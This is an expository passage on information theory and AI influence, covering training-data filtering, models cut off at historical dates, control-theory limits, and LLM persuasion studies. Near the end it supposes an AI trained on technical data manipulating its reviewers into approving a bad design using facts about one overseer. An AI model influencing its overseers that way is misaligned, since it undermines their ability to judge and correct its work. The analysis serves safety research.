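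More computing power has not yet helped models recover facts left out of their training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical passages from training data and found that the filter became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model would need 7,000 times as much computing power to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Models of this size are small by current standards, so the trend might reverse at a larger scale.

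Information about people would be harder to remove from training data than information about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. The Turkish word for water is a precise fact, whereas people's dislike of losing face is a general tendency implicit in so many stories, letters and news reports that no blocklist would catch them all.

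*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders instead of removing whole subjects. It does this in both the training text and later questions, so that the model cannot connect facts with particular names. This resembles renaming variables in stripped code, but the surrounding sentences remain, and a model could still learn from them that people make promises and resent those who break them.

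### Models with the future removed

Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain date. One of the largest models of this kind is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), it trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is over a thousand times as many words as a child hears by age 18.

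Later history is full of contingent facts, so these models test whether anyone could deduce such facts from an enormous record of what came before. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how surprising 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 were to several historical models. Surprise began to rise shortly before each model's cutoff date and was higher afterwards, as one would expect if the models could not predict later events.

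But rising surprise can have other causes, such as new vocabulary. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports a similar test on a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, using chronicles that historians compiled later. Surprise relative to a modern model rose after 1840, but it also rose for other models of old Chinese text, including one whose training collection contained the test chronicle. The rise alone therefore cannot show that a model lacks knowledge of the later period.

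It is also hard to keep later facts out. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that Talkie's developers avoided modern AI tools when converting scanned pages into text, because such tools can insert present-day facts into old documents. It adds that telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work reliably, so researchers have to remove the knowledge before training.

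Talkie's developers also gave it a Python programming test, with a few example programs in the prompt. One task was to write a decoder for a simple cipher after seeing the encoder. This is almost the reverse of the STEM proposal, since a model that has read only human text from before computers has to work with code. Because the prompt includes example programs, success would show that the model can learn from examples, but not that it could have deduced Python from its training text alone.

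### Code, automata and chess

If a model trained only on ordinary code could answer questions about people, it might have learned the answers from the comments rather than from the structure of the programs. Comments on GitHub may total more than a billion words.

Experiments with program-generated data come closer to a real test. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) trains networks for 60,000 steps on exercises defined by a program, then for 10,000 steps on ordinary text or code, and then tests how well they predict more of that text or code. One of the text collections has 7,818 children's stories of at most 512 characters each. At one bit per character, the stories hold up to 4 million bits, about a third of the best guess for the information in an adult's knowledge of English. The experiment can therefore show whether the exercises make English easier to learn, but not whether a network can work out any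 English from the exercises alone.

Finzi and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others, who trained models on cellular automata. Models trained on automata with complex behaviour did better on later tasks than models trained on simple ones. The automata contain nothing about people, so any benefit must come from general skills such as tracking patterns over long distances. Better performance on human language after training on technical data is therefore not enough to show that the data contain facts about human language.

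AlphaZero, which learned chess without training on human games, could discover from the rules that an opening is strong, but not that people call it the Sicilian Defence.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would start with random weights and use no human text and no data from models trained on human text. The researchers would also have to remove comments, names and messages from the code. They could then measure how many bits the network needs to store a sample of English, and compare that with the number for a network without technical training. They could not ask the network questions in English, because explaining the questions would supply reference data.

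A saving might still come from general skill. To check, the researchers could make scrambled copies of the sample by swapping letters consistently, for example by turning every *e* into a *k*. The copies would keep the original's grammar and repetitions but have different spellings. If the network had learned nothing specific to English spelling, the real sample would have only a 1% chance of being easier to predict than all of 99 random copies. To test for knowledge of meanings, the researchers could make other copies by swapping pairs of words, such as "water" and "stone", throughout the text.

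They would also need to know how small a clue the network could detect. They could put a known number of English comments back into the training data, train the network again, and repeat this with more comments until the real sample stands out from its twins. If even a thousand comments made no difference, a failure to find English in stripped code would be very weak evidence that the clues were missing. If ten were enough, the failure would be good evidence that the code held few clues a network of that size could use, though a larger network might still find some.

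## How little knowledge of people is enough to influence them?

Suppose a charity has two fundraising letters, one full of statistics and one that tells a child's story. To decide which to send to someone, the charity only needs to know which would work better on that person. This is at most one bit, even though a person's memory holds around a billion bits. Influence can take so little information because most facts about a person don't change which of the available actions would work best. In rate-distortion terms, an error about the person counts only if it leads the charity to send the wrong letter.

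More complicated plans take more bits to specify, but still not many. If a fundraiser on the phone can meet ten kinds of situation and has four possible replies to each, there are 4¹⁰ plans, or about a million, so 20 bits are enough to pick the best one. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, in a simple model of an environment with n states and m possible actions, someone who knew nothing about the environment gains n log₂ m bits about it by learning which plan is best.

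However, the 20 bits only select a plan from a list. Somebody has to write the 40 replies in a language the listener understands, which takes far more knowledge of people.

### What a controller has to know

Engineers face a similar question about machines. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how much a controller reduces a system's entropy, or disorder. A system that always ends up in the same state has zero entropy at the end, however uncertain its state was at the start. They compared open-loop controllers, which act without looking at the system, with closed-loop controllers, which first gather information about its state, and proved that

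ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction a closed-loop controller achieves, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction any open-loop controller could achieve. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's action C. Each bit of information the controller has about the system therefore allows at most one extra bit of reduction.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look at the lamp, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and removes the lamp's one bit of entropy by flipping the switch only when the lamp is off. If there were also a button that turned the lamp on whatever its current state, the controller would not need to look.

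The blog post *Proof Explained* goes through the proof. Consider only the cases in which a closed-loop controller chooses one particular action. It does the same thing in all of them, so it is no different from an open-loop controller that faces a narrower range of initial states, and it can reduce their entropy by at most ΔH_open. Averaging over all the actions gives

H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open,

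where X′ is the final state. Adding I(X;C), which equals H(X) − H(X|C), to both sides gives

H(X) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. The full reduction, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore no larger than the left-hand side, which proves the theorem.

The theorem is easy to misread because ΔH_open is the best result from any initial distribution, not necessarily the one the controller faces. *Proof Explained* illustrates this with a system of 32 states. If the controller names the current state, the system goes to state zero. Otherwise it goes to one of the other 31 states at random. Suppose the controller knows the system is in one of two equally likely states, neither of them zero. If it guesses, the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5. If it learns one more bit, it always names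 the right state and the entropy falls to zero, so one bit of information makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, because ΔH_open is zero here and the informed controller reduces the entropy by only one bit.

Suppose 100 people are each equally likely to support or oppose a plan, so their opinions have 100 bits of entropy. An argument that convinced everyone who heard it would remove all 100 bits, and the speaker would not need to know anyone's current opinion. But the speaker has to find this argument. If it is one of 1,024 candidates, identifying it takes ten bits of information about how people respond to arguments.

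The theorem does not count those ten bits, because I(X;C) covers only knowledge of the system's current state, and the theorem takes the system's responses to each action as given. *Proof Explained* leaves finding a similar theorem about knowledge of the responses as an open problem. A STEM AI would lack knowledge of how people respond, so the theorem sets no minimum on how much it would have to learn.

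### Wentworth's question

The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can make possible. Steering the world into one chosen outcome out of 2ⁿ equally likely ones counts as n bits of optimisation.

One answer is that there is no limit to how much control a small amount of knowledge can give. Suppose an online account controls 1,000 switches and has a 40-bit password. Someone who knows the password can choose any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, while someone who guesses gets in about once in a trillion tries. The 40 bits give 1,000 bits of control, and they would give a million if the account had a million switches. This is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_open includes the case where the password is certain from the start, so ΔH_open is already 1,000 bits.

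A common objection is that whoever built the account supplied most of the control. The person with the password must also know where to enter it and what the switches do. Writing out that knowledge in full may take more than 1,000 bits, although regular rules can be described briefly. The password is therefore useful only to someone who already knows a lot about the system.

People in authority can provide the same kind of leverage. If a minister decides whether to build a dam, one yes or no determines the course of a river and where thousands of people live. A correct fact about what the minister cares about could therefore have very large effects, even if it takes only a few bits to state. To use that fact, a reasoner would already need to know what a minister is.

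### How much does personal information add?

Experiments on persuasion can measure what a persuader gains from knowing more about its listener. The largest such study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

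Some of the models received personal information, which always included the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. A conversation without personal information moved opinions by 8.5 points on average. Adding it increased the effect by 0.43 points, or about 5%, and no version added more than one point.

Factual claims made a bigger difference. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies based on psychology did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values. Knowledge of the topic therefore seems to have mattered more than knowledge of the listener. But the topics were political, so the facts were mostly about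 people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their AI systems beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. The AI replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited an AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

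One explanation the researchers suggest is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to include one that suits the listener. If so, making more arguments can substitute for knowing the listener. A persuader who doesn't know which of eight arguments will work can make all eight, without the three bits of information needed to choose one. The same information-heavy approach worked on many kinds of people, since the AI's advantage over humans was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. Most of the effect was temporary, though, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

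Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a larger benefit from personal information. They assigned 900 people a topic and a side, and had them debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of moving participants towards its side than humans without it. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, its odds were 22% higher than those humans' odds, a difference that could easily be chance. Human debaters did not clearly benefit from the information.

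The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The information raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The study is therefore compatible with no benefit, a large benefit, or the small benefit found in the much larger experiment.

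Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not make dozens of claims. This difference in design might also matter, because choosing the right argument is presumably more important when there is room for only one.

Later results are also mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a persuader with unreliable information may do better to ignore it. Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which neither customised messages nor conversations worked better than a single basic argument. The result on tailoring agrees with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues,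 but they found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that asking which kind of tailoring works best is more useful than asking whether tailoring works. It cites conversations in which GPT-4 addressed the conspiracy theories that participants believed, and reduced those beliefs by about 21%. Some of that effect may come from good evidence rather than tailoring. But a persuader can't rebut a belief without knowing what it is, and couldn't learn that from a person's age and gender.

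### From a correlation to bits

Companies often predict people's traits from their behaviour online. If a trait and its prediction are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r, their mutual information is

I = −½ log₂ (1 − r²).

This is the formula used earlier for national values, with r² as the share of variance explained. At r = 0.56, r² is about 0.31, so the prediction provides about 0.27 bits.

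*Toward Psychoinformatics* describes a study of over 58,000 Facebook users by Kosinski and colleagues, who predicted five personality traits from the pages people had liked. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. The table converts these and two other values into bits and into the chance of correctly guessing whether someone is above or below average on the trait.

| Correlation | Bits about the trait | Chance of guessing the right half |
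|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.06 | 59% |
| 0.43 | 0.15 | 64% |
| 0.56 | 0.27 | 69% |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 86% |

Suppose the charity's letter with statistics works better on people who are above average on some trait, and the letter with the child's story works better on everyone else. The right letter gets a donation from 12% of people and the wrong one from 8%, so choosing at random gets 10%. A prediction that has a correlation of 0.56 with the trait, which provides 0.27 bits of information, would raise this to 10.8%, and perfect knowledge of the trait would raise it to 12%. If the right letter worked on 20% of people and the wrong one on nobody, the same prediction would raise donations from 10% to 13.8%.

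The value of personal information thus depends on how differently people respond to the same message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that these differences are small. Small differences would explain why tailoring added so little, though it might add more for messages that get more varied responses.

### People in general, a group and one overseer

The experiments varied only the information the models had about a participant's groups (through age and party) or about the participant individually (through their explanation of an opinion). Every model already had a great deal of information about people in general, such as what they worry about, what they accept as evidence and what they find rude. Even the smallest model in the 2025 experiments had been trained on 2.4 trillion tokens.

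The 0.43 points therefore measure the gain from personal information when the persuader is a model that has already learned a lot about people. No experiment here shows how persuasive a model would be if it had never been trained on human text.

Facts about people in general are probably the most useful for influence, because a persuader can use them on everyone. Technical data might reveal some of these facts, for example that people's attention is limited. Conversation also requires knowing a language, which is a fact about a particular group. Even the rough English described earlier, with only 3,000 words, would take about 490,000 bits.

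A fact about one overseer may take very few bits to specify. For example, whether a reviewer prefers diagrams or tables is a single bit. But a model can't infer that bit from knowledge of physics or of people in general, because that knowledge is equally consistent with a reviewer who has the opposite preference. The training data would have to contain some trace of that reviewer, such as code they wrote, and something that connects the trace to them.

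Some influence requires no knowledge of people. A correct proof can convince mathematicians whatever their personalities, and a good design for a bridge can persuade a city to build it. Developers would want a STEM AI to influence people this way. To deliberately win approval for a bad design, the AI would need some idea of how its reviewers judge designs.

### What people's replies add

Limits on training data apply only to what a system can know before it interacts with anyone. The data processing inequality covers a fixed set of data, and each reply from a person adds to that set. A typist produces about 10 bits per second, as estimated earlier, so someone who typed for half of a nine-minute conversation would provide about 2,700 bits, although many of these would be about the topic rather than the person.

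The system can also learn from replies how people respond to particular messages, which Touchette and Lloyd's theorem assumes is already known. Each message the system sends, paired with its reply, is a labelled example of cause and effect. A STEM AI's training data would contain few such examples about people.

The 2025 experiments show that such feedback is useful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model chose among them. Choosing one of 12 takes at most 3.6 bits, or about 25 bits over a seven-turn conversation. The method made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, about five times the average benefit of personal information, but made commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive.

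Learning from replies can also be slow. Suppose a letter will draw donations from 12% of a certain group if it suits them and 8% if it doesn't, and the charity considers both equally likely. Seeing whether one person donates provides only about 0.003 bits about which is true, so the charity would need to see more than 300 people's decisions to gain a full bit. A donor who explained their reasons could settle the question much faster, but only for a reader who understood the explanation.

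Touchette and Lloyd's inequality covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that researchers have found analogous limits for physical systems under repeated feedback. In a conversation, each reply can add to the information the system already has, so the total has no fixed limit as long as the exchange continues and the system stores that information.

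If developers made a system forget each conversation when it ended, the person would still remember it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had answers from a survey, and a third started afresh every day. Repeated contact did more than personalisation to change how close people felt to the AI and how competent and useful they found it. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

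However, people who feel close to an AI do not always do what it asks. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change whether they donated to charity.
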